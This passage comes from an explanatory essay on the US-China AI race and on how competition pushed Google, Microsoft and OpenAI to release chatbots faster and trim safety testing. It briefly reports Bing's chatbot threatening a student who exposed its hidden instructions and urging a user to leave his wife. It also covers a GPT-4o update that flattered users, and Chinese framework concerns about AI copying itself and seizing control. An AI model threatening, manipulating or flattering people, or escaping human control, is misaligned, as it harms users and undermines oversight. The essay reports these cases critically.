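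The Trump administration never enforced that last rule. In April 2025 it blocked sales of the H20. That summer it allowed them for 15% of the revenue, and in December it agreed to sales of the much more powerful H200 for 25%. Rendall and colleagues take the H200 decision as a sign that even the American government has not raced consistently.

In November 2026 the administration reversed course again. Most exporters now need a licence to send advanced chips to Singapore, Thailand, Malaysia, Indonesia or Brazil, according to AsiaOne's *US to curb China's access to AI chips as Trump heads* (2026). Data centres abroad that supply a lot of computing power to Chinese companies have 90 days to get a licence or may face export restrictions. The department did not formally withdraw the Biden rule until then, and in the meantime billions of dollars' worth of restricted chips had gone to data centres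 that Chinese AI companies used. A day later Nvidia left licensed sales to China out of its forecast, although it had made $2.4 billion from them in its third quarter, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia Stops Selling AI Chips to China Despite US Approval* (2026).

It is hard to find a consistent theory of the race in this record. The Biden administration acted as if a lead in computing power might decide it. In 2025, Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, thought America would win if the world ran on American technology. By that reasoning, selling chips to China would help America win.

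### The case for leading first

The strongest arguments for racing accept that powerful AI is dangerous. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one in his June 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*. He thought AI could plausibly do the work of an AI researcher by 2027. Millions of copies working together might then make a decade of progress in a year, and the country that had them could gain a decisive strategic advantage. He compared this to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons two or three decades more advanced destroyed a large Iraqi army and lost few soldiers. If AI produces decades of military progress in a few years, a country two years behind could be as outmatched as Iraq was.

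The next step in his argument matters most for governance. A country that is two months ahead cannot stop to fix a dangerous system, but one that is two years ahead can spend some of that time on safety. It can also offer its rivals a share of the benefits if they agree not to build the most dangerous systems. On this view, the lead has to come first because good governance depends on it. (Aschenbrenner also started an investment fund based on his forecasts, which by 2026 reportedly managed over $1.5 billion.)

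Dario Amodei puts more weight on political systems. An autocrat with powerful AI could watch everybody and would no longer depend on soldiers and officials who might refuse an order, so a dictatorship might become permanent. In *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024), he proposed that a group of democracies build AI quickly while denying their rivals the necessary chips. They would then offer other countries the economic benefits of AI if they became democratic, and use a stronger military to deter those that refused. Altman has similarly argued that democracies should get to AGI first (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, *Against racing to AGI*, 2025).

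People who don't admire the American government can still find this persuasive if they think that elections, courts and a free press make abuses easier to correct, and that China's use of AI against the Uyghurs shows what can happen without them. The commission also made the practical point that the countries that lead in a technology usually write its standards. If the democracies fell behind, any rules they passed might apply only to second-rate systems.

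The model by Armstrong and colleagues, in which a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 0.5 gave a safety level of 0.4, supports part of the argument. If export controls lengthen the lead to 0.3, safety rises to 0.6. But if the controls also make each side dread the other's victory more, raising enmity to 0.75, safety falls back to 0.4. In this model, a policy of leading first improves safety only if it increases the lead by a larger proportion than it increases enmity.

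A national lead is also different from a company's lead. American companies could be two years ahead of China but only two months ahead of one another. None of them could then take Aschenbrenner's pause without falling behind the others, unless the government imposed it on all of them. He expected the government to take charge of AGI development by about 2028, which would solve this problem. But most companies that cite the Chinese threat have asked for less government involvement, except as a customer.

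### The critics of the race narrative

*An AI Race for Strategic Advantage* (Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2018), written within four months of the Chinese plan, was one of the earliest critiques of the race rhetoric. Cave and Ó hÉigeartaigh distinguished the risks of the rhetoric from the risks of an actual race and of somebody winning it. They argued that the rhetoric alone could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance and could make conflict more likely. They acknowledged that it reflected some real changes, including China's new goals and companies' competition for a small pool of researchers, but thought AI researchers could help describe the technology in ways that encouraged cooperation. A year later, an essay shared by CNAS (2019), a security think tank in Washington, argued that the perception of a race was more dangerous than falling behind because it would make every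 country rush to deploy unsafe systems.

Later critics went further and denied that there was much of a race between the two states. Ó hÉigeartaigh concluded that American actors were almost entirely responsible for creating and promoting the story of a Chinese race to superintelligence. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes a passage that describes the existing race to AGI as mostly between companies based in the United States. This fits the history of DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, whose founders' private emails and demands were mainly about one another and Google.

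Arbel and Tokson (2026), in *The AI Race Isn't Real*, object to the race metaphor. The space race ended when someone reached the Moon, but competition in AI has no such endpoint, so a country could win for good only by disabling its rival. Knowledge about AI also spreads between competitors. Google published the design behind modern language models in 2017, and OpenAI used it to overtake Google. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept its methods secret. But competitors could see from the release that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own version four months later. If the leader's progress also helps its rivals advance, moving faster may not lengthen its lead.

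Arbel and Tokson accept that some leads last because they rest on factories and long experience, such as those in stealth aircraft and in the machines that make advanced chips. They also consider that recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces more capable AI, could turn a small lead into a huge one. But they expect diminishing returns, with factories and electricity as the eventual limits. Recursive self-improvement has hardly begun, so this is a forecast, and Aschenbrenner's argument depends on the opposite one.

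Their argument about leaks suggests that racing is futile, but it doesn't make racing look any safer. If knowledge spreads within months, neither side can stay ahead for long, and whichever side leads will always have a rival close behind. Short leads like these are the most dangerous in the 2013 model.

### What China has been doing

Chinese government plans mostly support the critics. The AI+ Initiative, which the State Council launched in August 2025, aims to spread AI through industry, science, public services and daily life, with over 70% of the country using new AI devices and agents by 2027. Transformer finds no reference to AGI or superintelligence in it. The 15th Five-Year Plan of March 2026 does promise to "explore development paths for general artificial intelligence", but that wording does not suggest a crash programme. The government is taking central control of where companies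 build data centres (Osaji, 2026, *China Is Running a Different AI Race*), but it has not pooled the country's chips for one big project.

Osaji argues that Beijing expects to gain influence more through cheap models that anyone can download than through owning the most powerful one. That strategy is still an attempt to lead, so it counts as a race to AI in the ordinary sense, but not as a sprint towards a decisive strategic advantage.

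American AI companies have also attracted more investment than Chinese ones. Zhipu, one of the best-known Chinese AI start-ups, had raised about $2 billion by early 2026, while Microsoft alone had put $13 billion into OpenAI. In June 2026 DeepSeek raised over 50 billion yuan (about $7 billion) in its first round of outside funding, according to Lin (2026). The round was large by Chinese standards, but American private investors had put about 40 times as much into AI the year before. Official figures probably miss some Chinese spending, since local governments and state banks also pay for data centres. In January 2025 the state-owned Bank of China promised the industry 1 trillion yuan of financing over five years.

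In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that the United States had about 75% of the capacity of the AI supercomputers it could identify, and China about 15%. Liang Wenfeng, who founded DeepSeek, told investors at a private meeting in May 2026 that the company had the equivalent of about 20,000 of Nvidia's H-series chips, according to a transcript that leaked in July (ifeng, 2026). He thought China was 12 to 18 months behind the United States and was trying to catch up using a twentieth of the computing power. He also thought that Chinese chips worked well enough, but that factories could not make enough of them.

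Liang's figures suggest that the chip controls helped to hold Chinese companies back, though lack of money surely did too. The figures also weaken one of the critics' arguments. Liang believes that larger models are better and said that only a lack of resources has kept DeepSeek from building them. If other Chinese laboratories think likewise, they spent modestly mainly because they couldn't afford more.

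He told investors that DeepSeek pursues only "the main line of AGI" and that its products are by-products. He plans to develop AI agents, then models that keep learning after training, which he expects to develop their own successors. Li and Wen (2026) of the *National Business Daily* confirmed the transcript with an institution that had invested in DeepSeek. Like Altman in 2017, he was seeking money from the people he was speaking to, but he also told them not to expect quick profits, which makes him more believable.

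Liang is not alone. *Trump on superintelligence* (jacquesthibs, 2026) reports that Zhipu wants its next model to train itself entirely, and that Tencent's chief AI scientist has called recursive self-improvement "a very plain idea". In *How China Thinks About AI* (Thompson, 2026), the economist Martin Chorzempa says Chinese companies are more serious about AGI than most people believe. These companies see themselves as fast followers and expect to borrow American solutions to safety and security problems. However, Chinese laboratories tend to mean something more modest by AGI. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* gives their definition as "smart enough to do human work" and describes AGI as one of several long-term goals.

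Some analysts think that the state shares these ambitions. CSET's *Wuhan's AI Development* argues that DeepSeek's rise confirmed a race to AGI, and attributes that goal to the national government as well as to companies and institutes. A national AI fund joined DeepSeek's June investors, so the state now owns part of a company whose only declared aim is AGI. This does not prove that Beijing shares the aim, since governments also invest in successful companies for jobs and prestige. In late 2026, the claim that nobody in China is racing to AGI is harder to defend than it was in 2024. The most defensible reading is that several Chinese companies are trying to build AGI, though they are behind, while their government wants AI mainly for its economy, its army and its control over society.

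### China's binding rules

The Chinese government probably cared about more than winning the race, because it imposed AI rules on its own companies before most Western governments did. China's rules on recommendation algorithms took effect in March 2022. Companies had to let users turn off personalised recommendations, could not use algorithms to charge some customers unfairly high prices, and had to register influential algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator. From January 2023, makers of deepfake tools had to label realistic fakes.

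In April 2023, five months after ChatGPT came out, the regulator published draft rules for generative AI. They would have required companies to guarantee that their training data was accurate and their systems' output was true. If a system produced forbidden content, the company would have had three months to retrain it to prevent a recurrence. No developer of language models could have fully met those terms, because the models learn from huge amounts of unchecked text and sometimes make things up.

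The final version, which took effect that August, was much softer. Companies now had to take effective measures to improve accuracy. The three-month deadline and a set of specific fines were dropped. The rules no longer applied to companies that developed or used such systems without offering them to the public in China. Six other bodies, including the main economic planning agency, issued the rules jointly with the internet regulator, and a new article gave development and security equal weight.

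Competition was probably one reason for the change. ChatGPT had shown how far ahead the Americans were, China's economy was weak, and Chinese companies and scholars complained that the draft would hold the industry back. But rules that were impossible to follow would have needed rewriting even without foreign competition. The regulator still required chatbots that could influence public opinion to pass a security assessment before the public could use them. Baidu presented its chatbot in March but could not open it to everyone until the end of August. No American company needed the government's permission to release a model that year, and the EU's AI Act did not enter into force until August 2024.

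China's rules for generative AI mainly protect the Communist Party. They require AI to uphold "core socialist values" and not threaten state power, so a chatbot can fail its assessment for answering honestly about Tiananmen Square. The rules offer little protection against an AI system that escapes its makers' control, but they show that a government can impose burdens on its own AI companies during a race when it fears something more than falling behind.

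The Chinese authorities have since paid more attention to loss of control. *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026), a Reuters report in The Straits Times, traces this concern to a safety framework that the regulator oversaw in September 2024. Its drafters could not rule out that future AI might obtain resources, copy itself and compete with humans for control. A new version a year later added the possibility of a sudden leap in intelligence. Neither version is a law. In May 2026 the regulator and other agencies issued guidelines under which developers of AI agents should be able to detect and block improper behaviour.

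China has partly kept to its 2017 timetable. By 2025 it had binding regulations on several kinds of AI and a working system of security assessments, but no general AI law. In August 2026 a foreign ministry official told a United Nations meeting that China was speeding up research into broader legislation.

### If only one side thinks it is racing

China could still be a competitor to the United States even if it is not racing to AGI, though some critics conclude otherwise. If the Chinese government does have large ambitions, it may have good reasons to play them down, particularly while its rival controls the best chips. A follower can also put pressure on a leader without sharing its goal, because in the 2013 model the runner-up only has to be close. Chinese companies that give away nearly equal models take customers from American companies, whatever their government thinks about superintelligence.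 And a government can change its intentions faster than it can build data centres, so a country that builds up computing power for factories and hospitals could later use it for something else.

Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, takes a middle position in Thompson's interviews. He thinks the two countries face something like a prisoner's dilemma. But he doubts that the first to reach superintelligence would gain a decisive strategic advantage, because specialists in nuclear weapons find it hard to believe that AI could cancel out a rival's deterrent. If he is right, a country that came second would lose money and influence but not its independence, so the race would justify fewer shortcuts.

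The usual argument against an American slowdown, that China would carry on and win, also depends on whether China is leading its own race or following an American one. If China were leading its own, it might carry on. But Chinese companies that depend on American discoveries to show them what works would probably slow down too, at least for a while, if fewer discoveries came out.

Talk of an AI race may yet bring one about. Rendall and colleagues warn that China may feel forced to race if this story takes hold, and Arbel and Tokson describe how each country takes the other's investment as evidence of a threat. Samm Sacks, a specialist on Chinese technology policy, was at an AI conference in Shanghai in July 2025 when the White House released its AI Action Plan, which opened by declaring a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant pointed out that this declaration made life very hard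 for people in China who were arguing for safety guardrails.

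## ChatGPT and the rush to release, 2022–2025

OpenAI, a San Francisco company with about 375 employees, changed how Google and Microsoft released AI while American officials were worrying about China. It released its chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022 and gained more than a million users in five days. Two months later Rumman Chowdhury, who had led Twitter's machine-learning ethics team, said that people had expected China to put pressure on American companies, but that the pressure seemed to be coming from start-ups. No American law required tests before release, so caution depended on the companies' own reviewers, principles and boards.

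### Why Google held back

Google announced a chatbot called Meena in 2020 but judged it too risky to release, according to three anonymous people cited in *In AI race, Microsoft and Google choose speed over caution*, an April 2023 *New York Times* investigation reprinted by Communications Today. Google opened only a limited version of a later chatbot, LaMDA, to the public. At a staff meeting in December 2022, employees asked whether the company had missed an opportunity. Jeff Dean, its head of AI, answered that Google faced much more "reputational risk" and was moving "more conservatively than a small startup". According to Newsio (2022), which carried CNBC's account of the meeting, Dean also said the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout because the models made things up when they were unsure.

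Google also had commercial reasons to wait. Grant and Metz of the *New York Times* noted that advertising brought in more than 80% of its revenue. Amr Awadallah, a former Google employee with a competing start-up, told them that people who get a perfect answer won't click on any ads. Timnit Gebru, who had co-led Google's Ethical AI team, thought the company had simply lacked a strong enough business incentive to risk its reputation. She said this in a *Washington Post* report that *The Philadelphia Inquirer* reprinted as *Big Tech was moving cautiously on AI. Then came ChatGPT* (2023). If she was right, Google's earlier caution is poor evidence of how much it valued safety, and a large enough market would eventually have ended that caution.

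Earlier failures had also made the big companies nervous. Microsoft withdrew its chatbot Tay in 2016, after less than a day, because users had provoked it into writing racist messages. In November 2022, Meta withdrew Galactica, a model for summarising science, after three days. The company's chatbot BlenderBot stayed online but attracted little interest, and Yann LeCun, Meta's chief AI scientist, said it was boring "because it was made safe".

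In a March 2023 statement of its views, Anthropic wrote that it had trained the first version of Claude in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. By holding Claude back, Anthropic avoided starting a race over chatbots. It began to deploy Claude soon after another company started that race, once the gap between Claude and the best public models had narrowed.

### Thirteen days to build ChatGPT

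OpenAI had planned to release its next model, GPT-4, in early 2023. In mid-November 2022, its executives told staff to release a chatbot within two weeks, using an updated version of the two-year-old GPT-3. Some executives feared that a rival would release a chatbot first, and they also wanted feedback to help improve GPT-4. Three anonymous people with knowledge of the company gave this account to the *New York Times* columnist Kevin Roose, whose column Picciano (2023) reprinted in *ChatGPT Is Kicking Off an A.I. Arms Race!*. OpenAI declined to comment. By this account, fear of a rival influenced the release before anyone knew how large the market was.

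Sam Altman did not tell OpenAI's nonprofit board about the decision to launch ChatGPT. Helen Toner, a director at the time, said in a May 2024 interview that the board had learned of ChatGPT on Twitter. The TechCrunch report *Elon Musk’s lawsuit is putting OpenAI’s safety record under the microscope* describes how the matter came up again at the 2026 trial of Musk's lawsuit.

Two months after its release, ChatGPT had more than 30 million users by one anonymous count and 100 million by other estimates. Altman tried to play down its popularity. When Greg Brockman tweeted that ChatGPT had reached two million users, Altman asked him to delete the tweet, according to two people who saw the exchange. Two people familiar with Altman's views said he worried that too much excitement could provoke a regulatory backlash.

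### Google's "code red"

Within weeks of ChatGPT's release, Google's management declared a "code red". Grant and Metz obtained a memo and an audio recording which showed that Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, had upended the work of many groups to respond to ChatGPT. Google reassigned staff from research and its Trust and Safety department to help build and release AI products.

According to The New York Times' *Inside the A.I. Arms Race That Changed Silicon Valley Forever* (2023), the whole agenda changed in nine days. Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, had to persuade the Advanced Technology Review Council, a group of executives that discussed the safety of new products, to abandon its usual caution. In a recording, Jen Gennai, the director of Google's Responsible Innovation group, recalled Walker telling the council, "This is the company priority" and "Let's get in line." By repeating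 this, she was telling her own staff how they would have to work. She also said that some executives had insisted on maintaining safety standards.

*Google's Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (Insurance Journal, 2023) draws on Bloomberg's interviews with 18 current and former workers and its review of internal documents. Google scored each product on several measures before release. In December, Gennai told her group that a product would still need to score 100% on child safety but could launch with a fairness score of perhaps "80, 85 percent."

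Google announced its chatbot, Bard, in February 2023, and a promotional video for it contained a factual error. The mistake wiped more than $100 billion off the company's market value (Bove, 2023, *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he hopes Google is ready to compete*). Google had been right that its mistakes would cost more than a start-up's. But investors were also worried that Google was falling behind, so more caution would not necessarily have reassured them.

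One employee who tested Bard before its release called it "a pathological liar", and another wrote that its scuba-diving advice could kill people, according to screenshots that Bloomberg saw. Nearly 7,000 people viewed an internal message that ended "please do not launch".

In March two of Gennai's reviewers recommended blocking the release. According to two anonymous people, Gennai removed that recommendation from their report and made the risks sound less severe. She replied that the reviewers were not supposed to judge whether to proceed, because Bard was an experiment, and that she had "actually added more risks and harms". She also said that a group of senior leaders had decided on a limited launch with more safeguards and disclaimers. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March. The company said responsible AI remained a top priority, and some employees told Bloomberg that Bard was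 safer than competing chatbots.

The two sides therefore agree that reviewers opposed the launch and that their superiors went ahead, but disagree about whether the reviewers had any right to object. Ethics reviews were almost entirely voluntary for most Google products, according to two employees, so the reviewers never had much power.

Google had arguably been too slow. Some of its engineers complained that it never released its best work for fear of bad publicity. Before the code red, they sometimes had to test ideas on other companies' models because they could not easily access Google's own. Gaurav Nemade, who had managed its chatbot work until 2020, saw "some positive changes" in the new urgency. A review process that protects a company's image can easily block a harmless product, so loosening it does not always make people less safe.

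Pichai wrote in a newspaper article that May that "building AI responsibly is the only race that really matters", according to Competition Policy International's *Google Says AI ‘Not A Race’ As Microsoft Launches Upgrades*.

### Bing and the limits on long chats

Microsoft was much more willing to talk about racing. Its search engine, Bing, had about 3% of the market against Google's 93%, so it had little to lose in search. When Microsoft presented a new Bing with a chatbot from OpenAI on 7 February 2023, its chief executive, Satya Nadella, announced that "a race starts today", as Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman* records. He told another interviewer that he hoped Google would have to respond, and added, "I want people to know that we made them dance."

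Within days, testers had published strange and hostile conversations with the chatbot, which sometimes called itself Sydney, its internal code name. In a two-hour exchange with Roose, it declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. It also threatened a student who had published its hidden instructions. Microsoft explained in *The new Bing & Edge*, a post on the first week, that sessions of 15 or more questions could confuse the model and that it tended to copy the user's tone. Microsoft then limited users to five exchanges per session and 50 per day.

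A few days later, as it began to relax the limits, Microsoft wrote in another post that internal testing would not typically find such long conversations, which was why it had opened Bing to a limited group. This was a reasonable argument, because testers in 169 countries will try things that no one in a laboratory would think of, and Microsoft fixed the worst of the problem within two weeks, before the product reached the general public. But a user in India had complained on Microsoft's own support forum in November 2022, before the launch, that a chatbot called Sydney was misbehaving. Microsoft's engineers could also have tested two-hour conversations themselves.

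Microsoft gained little from its hurry. By the end of 2023, Nadella was calling his challenge to Google "exuberance", according to The Decoder's *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella says he overhyped Bing chat for search* (2023).

### Microsoft's ethics team

Ethicists and other employees at Microsoft had objected in writing almost a year before the launch, warning that such a chatbot could flood Facebook groups with disinformation and weaken people's critical thinking. In October 2022 Microsoft moved most of its large Ethics and Society team, which helped product leaders design and build responsibly, to other groups. The newsletter Platformer obtained a recording of a meeting that month at which John Montgomery, an AI executive, said that the pressure from Nadella and the chief technology officer to get OpenAI's models to customers quickly was "very, very high". In March 2023 Microsoft laid off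 the few who remained on the team.

Natasha Crampton, Microsoft's chief responsible AI officer, replied that hundreds of employees still worked on ethics. The layoffs also came during much larger cuts across the company, made for ordinary financial reasons. But the recording is unusually direct evidence, because in it an executive tells the affected employees why their team is shrinking. It dates from before ChatGPT came out, so Microsoft was acting on a chance to get ahead of its competitors rather than reacting to a rival's success.

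Sam Schillace, another Microsoft executive, gave the general reasoning in an internal email that the *New York Times* saw in 2023. He called it an "absolutely fatal error" to worry at that moment about problems the company could fix later. He wrote that the first company to offer a product would win in the long run, and that "sometimes the difference is measured in weeks". Bing came out six weeks before Bard but did not win in the long run.

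### A fifth of OpenAI's computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI created a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out how people could control AI systems much more capable than humans. It promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years", meaning the chips and time needed to train and run models. Ten months later both leaders had resigned and OpenAI had disbanded the team of about 25.

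In *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power*, Kahn (2024) cites half a dozen anonymous sources who said the team never received close to 20%. Managers routinely turned down its requests for extra chips. OpenAI did not respond to Kahn's questions. According to Tech Brew, a 2026 *New Yorker* investigation put the actual share at around 1–2%, on the oldest hardware.

OpenAI's promise of computing power was so vague that it is hard to say exactly whether the company broke it. One of Kahn's sources said that nobody had told the team whether it meant a fifth every year, 5% a year for four years, or very little until the fourth year. If it meant the last of these, OpenAI could not have broken it by May 2024. But if OpenAI had intended to provide most of the computing power later, it would have had little reason to disband the team first.

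Leike publicly criticised OpenAI on 17 May 2024, writing that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products" and that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". Altman and Brockman thanked him and promised "rigorous testing" and "a very tight feedback loop". They emphasised testing the models OpenAI was then building over theories about controlling future ones. Chat GPT Is Eating the World's *Major controversy erupts at OpenAI* (2024) found the reply short on specifics.

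OpenAI said it had moved the researchers into its wider research division instead of keeping them in a separate team. Holmes considered the case for this in *Why OpenAI’s Safety Reorg Might Actually Be a Good Idea*. Safety researchers who work alongside the people training a model can influence it earlier. But they also lose a leader who can argue for their budget, and Kahn's sources thought losing Sutskever had badly hurt the team.

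Leike joined Anthropic later that month, so competition between laboratories also gave a dissatisfied safety researcher another place to work. Daniel Kokotajlo, who resigned from OpenAI because he had "gradually lost trust in OpenAI leadership", said that nearly half of the staff working on the long-term risks of AGI had left by August (Goldman, 2024, *Exodus at OpenAI*). Later that year, OpenAI disbanded its AGI Readiness team, which studied how to prepare for AGI.

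Many of these witnesses stayed anonymous because OpenAI's exit agreements allowed it to take back the shares of former employees who criticised it. Altman said he had not known about the provision, that the company had never used it, and that he was "genuinely embarrassed". The provision probably kept some critics quiet, which makes it harder to tell how many of their colleagues agreed with those who spoke out.

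### The board that fired Altman

OpenAI's strongest internal safeguard was its nonprofit board, which could dismiss the chief executive. The board dismissed Sam Altman on 17 November 2023, but within five days he was back and most of the directors who had removed him were leaving.

Tasha McCauley, one of those directors, testified in 2026 that the board could not trust what Altman told it. For example, she said he had wrongly claimed that the legal department had exempted GPT-4 Turbo from review by OpenAI's internal safety board, according to *Sam Altman had a bad day in court*, a Business Insider article reprinted by Sarkari Forms. Rosie Campbell, who had worked on AGI Readiness, testified that Microsoft had put a version of GPT-4 into Bing in India before the safety board had evaluated it. She did not think this model was very dangerous, but wanted OpenAI to make a habit of following its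 own rules before it built one that was.

Both women testified under oath, but for Musk's side, and OpenAI's lawyers got Campbell to agree that OpenAI's approach to safety was probably better than that of Musk's own AI company. OpenAI can also point to a review of the dismissal that the law firm WilmerHale carried out for the new board. In March 2024 OpenAI said the firm had concluded that the old board acted because of a breakdown in trust, not because of concerns about product safety or the pace of development. However, the review did not produce a written report.

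Competition played a clearer role in the board's defeat. Microsoft had offered jobs to everyone at OpenAI. Campbell signed the staff letter demanding Altman's return because she feared that her colleagues would otherwise end up at Microsoft, which she expected to care even less about safety. Employees could also sell their shares at the time, which gave them a financial reason to want the company intact. A board can hardly dismiss a chief executive if a richer competitor is ready to hire the whole staff.

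### Less time to test

In July 2024 anonymous OpenAI employees told the *Washington Post* that they had squeezed the tests for catastrophic risks from a new model, GPT-4o, into one week to meet a May launch date. They said the company had planned the launch party before it knew whether the model was safe. OpenAI presented GPT-4o on 13 May, a day before Google's annual developer conference, which may explain why it didn't want to move the date. A spokeswoman said the company had not cut corners, but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

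The *Financial Times* reported in April 2025 that OpenAI had further reduced the time for tests. Eight people familiar with the process said that staff and outside groups now had days for work that had once taken months. One person who had tested GPT-4 said that testers had found some of its dangerous abilities only after two months. Some testers had less than a week with o3, which OpenAI released that month. OpenAI answered that automated tests had made the work faster, and its head of safety systems said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. METR, an independent organisation that tested o3 before release, also wrote publicly that it had done so "in a relatively short time".

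Automation plausibly explains part of the change, since a program can put thousands of questions to a model overnight. It is less effective at finding abilities that nobody has thought to look for, and a person took two months to find such abilities in GPT-4.

The best-documented failure came the same month, when OpenAI updated GPT-4o and the model began to flatter users and agree with almost anything they said. In its own account, OpenAI admitted that some expert testers had thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. It released the update anyway because users in a trial had liked it, a decision it later called wrong. It withdrew the update within days. The account is reliable because it counts against the company that wrote it, but it does not mention a rival. A monopolist might also have overridden its testers to give users what they seemed to want.

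By late 2025, three years after Google's emergency, OpenAI was under pressure in turn, and Altman declared his own "code red" over Google's Gemini 3. According to Goldman (2025), he wrote in a memo that OpenAI would release a new reasoning model the following week, and that the model had beaten Gemini 3 in internal tests.

### The clause on rivals' releases

On 15 April 2025 OpenAI published a new version of its frontier safety policy, the Preparedness Framework. If another developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards, the policy allows OpenAI to lower its own requirements for that kind of risk. OpenAI must first confirm that the situation has changed and judge that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the adjustment publicly and keep its safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

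The reasoning is sound but incomplete. If anyone can get help with a biological weapon from a rival's model, a refusal by ChatGPT mostly sends the attacker elsewhere. OpenAI would annoy legitimate users, who also run into these refusals, for very little benefit. Anthropic's October 2024 policy contained a similar provision, but Anthropic promised that if it ever used the provision, it would also press the American government for regulation.

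Suppose that company A has strong safeguards and company B releases an equally dangerous model with weak ones. The clause lets A weaken its safeguards until they are only slightly stronger than B's. Even if B has the same clause, it cannot cite A's change as a reason to weaken its own safeguards, because A's are still stronger. The least careful frontier company could therefore bring every other company's safeguards down close to its own level, though the clause does not create an endless race to the bottom. OpenAI would also judge whether the conditions were met, at a time when it was losing customers to the company in question.

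In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI said it would stop competing if a careful rival came close to building AGI. Under the 2025 policy, it may continue with weaker safeguards if a rival is careless, though the policy does not show that OpenAI has done so.

### Evidence of care

OpenAI spent more than six months making GPT-4 safer after training it, and brought in over 50 outside experts to look for dangers. It released the model in March 2023 and described the results in a system card, a document on the model's risks and safeguards. OpenAI wrote there that it was worried about "racing dynamics leading to a decline in safety standards". It had asked forecasters how to avoid speeding up its rivals, and they suggested waiting another six months and launching more quietly. OpenAI launched without the extra wait, and by then Microsoft had already been offering a version of GPT-4 in Bing for five weeks.

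In June 2024 OpenAI delayed GPT-4o's voice mode by a month, partly to make it better at refusing certain content. In July 2025 it postponed a model it planned to let anyone download, because it wanted to run more safety tests and could not withdraw the model after release. By then government institutes in Britain and the United States were also testing some models before release, which no one had done for GPT-3.

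System cards became normal, but companies sometimes published them late or not at all. OpenAI published the card for GPT-4o in August 2024, almost three months after releasing the model. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025 and published a short card about three weeks later. OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a card, saying it was not a frontier model. By 2025, companies were testing for more kinds of danger than in 2022, but often with less time for each model. Both trends are compatible with competition, since a company may invest in better tests over the years and still cut them short in the week before a launch.

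### How far competition was the cause

The evidence that competition hastened releases is strongest for Google. In December 2022 its head of AI told employees that the technology wasn't ready for a broad rollout, and less than four months later the company released Bard over the objections of its own reviewers. Google improved its safeguards in between, but the obvious change was ChatGPT, and the memo and the recordings confirm that executives were reacting to it. At Microsoft, Schillace's email and the recording of Montgomery show executives using the need to be first as a reason to hurry and to put off dealing with known problems.

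The evidence from OpenAI is more mixed. Fear of a rival apparently affected when it launched ChatGPT, and probably affected the testing of GPT-4o and o3, though most of the witnesses are anonymous. It is much less certain that competition deprived the Superalignment team of chips. Five of Kahn's sources said the shortage got worse after the fight over Altman's dismissal, and another said it had existed from the start. None of them described an executive refusing a request for chips because of what Google or Anthropic was doing. OpenAI had a limited number of chips, and it could make money by using them for products even if no competitor was close.

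It is also hard to measure how much safety the companies lost. Most of the known harm from the early chatbots was embarrassment and bad advice, and Microsoft and OpenAI corrected their worst public mistakes within weeks. The reviewers may have been too cautious, or the models of 2023 may not yet have been capable enough for a skipped test to matter much.

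## The turn to governance in 2023, from the pause letter to Seoul

On 29 March 2023 the British government published a plan for AI that involved no new laws. Ten weeks later the prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host an international summit on AI safety. The American government moved about as fast. By May 2024 both countries had institutes to test new models, China had signed a declaration that mentioned catastrophic harm from AI, and 16 companies had promised not to develop a model at all if they could not keep its risks tolerable. Of the main steps along the way, only one had the force of law:

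| Step | What it asked, and of whom | Legal force |
|---|---|---|
| Open letter, March 2023 | All laboratories to stop training models stronger than GPT-4 for six months | None |
| Altman's testimony, May 2023 | Congress to license the most capable models | None, as Congress passed no such law |
| Statement on extinction, May 2023 | Nothing specific of anyone | None |
| White House commitments, July 2023 | Seven companies, later 16, to test, protect and report on future models | None of their own |
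| Executive Order 14110, October 2023 | Developers of the largest models to report their plans and test results | Binding until January 2025 |
| Bletchley Declaration, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU to study the risks together | None |
| Seoul commitments, May 2024 | 16 companies, later 20, to publish risk thresholds and keep to them | None |

### The pause letter, Hinton and the extinction statement

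Eight days after OpenAI released GPT-4, the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) called on all AI laboratories to stop training more powerful systems for at least six months. The open letter described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" and proposed that they use the time to agree on safety rules that outside experts would audit. OpenAI had recently written that the most advanced developers might at some point have to limit how fast they increased computing power, and the signers replied that this point had come.

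The institute recognized that a laboratory that paused alone would lose ground to its competitors, so the letter called for a public, verifiable pause that included all the main developers. It also called for governments to impose a moratorium if the developers did not agree quickly. But nobody outside OpenAI could have checked whether a new model was more powerful than GPT-4. OpenAI had not disclosed GPT-4's size or the computing power used to train it, citing "the competitive landscape" as one reason.

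More than 1,100 people had signed the pause letter by 29 March, as Kahn reported in *Elon Musk and Apple cofounder Steve Wozniak among over 1,100 who sign* (2023), and 27,565 had signed by 5 May. They included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of deep learning. Musk signed too, although he had registered his own AI company, xAI, earlier in March. Altman said the letter lacked technical nuance and that OpenAI was not yet training GPT-5. Eric Schmidt, who had chaired the national security commission on AI, opposed a pause because he thought it would simply benefit China.

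On 1 May Geoffrey Hinton announced that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the dangers of AI. He no longer believed that machines would take 30 to 50 years or more to become smarter than people. He told the *New York Times* that Google had been a "proper steward" of the technology until Microsoft threatened its search business. Hinton had not signed the March letter, because he thought people in China would continue even if Americans stopped.

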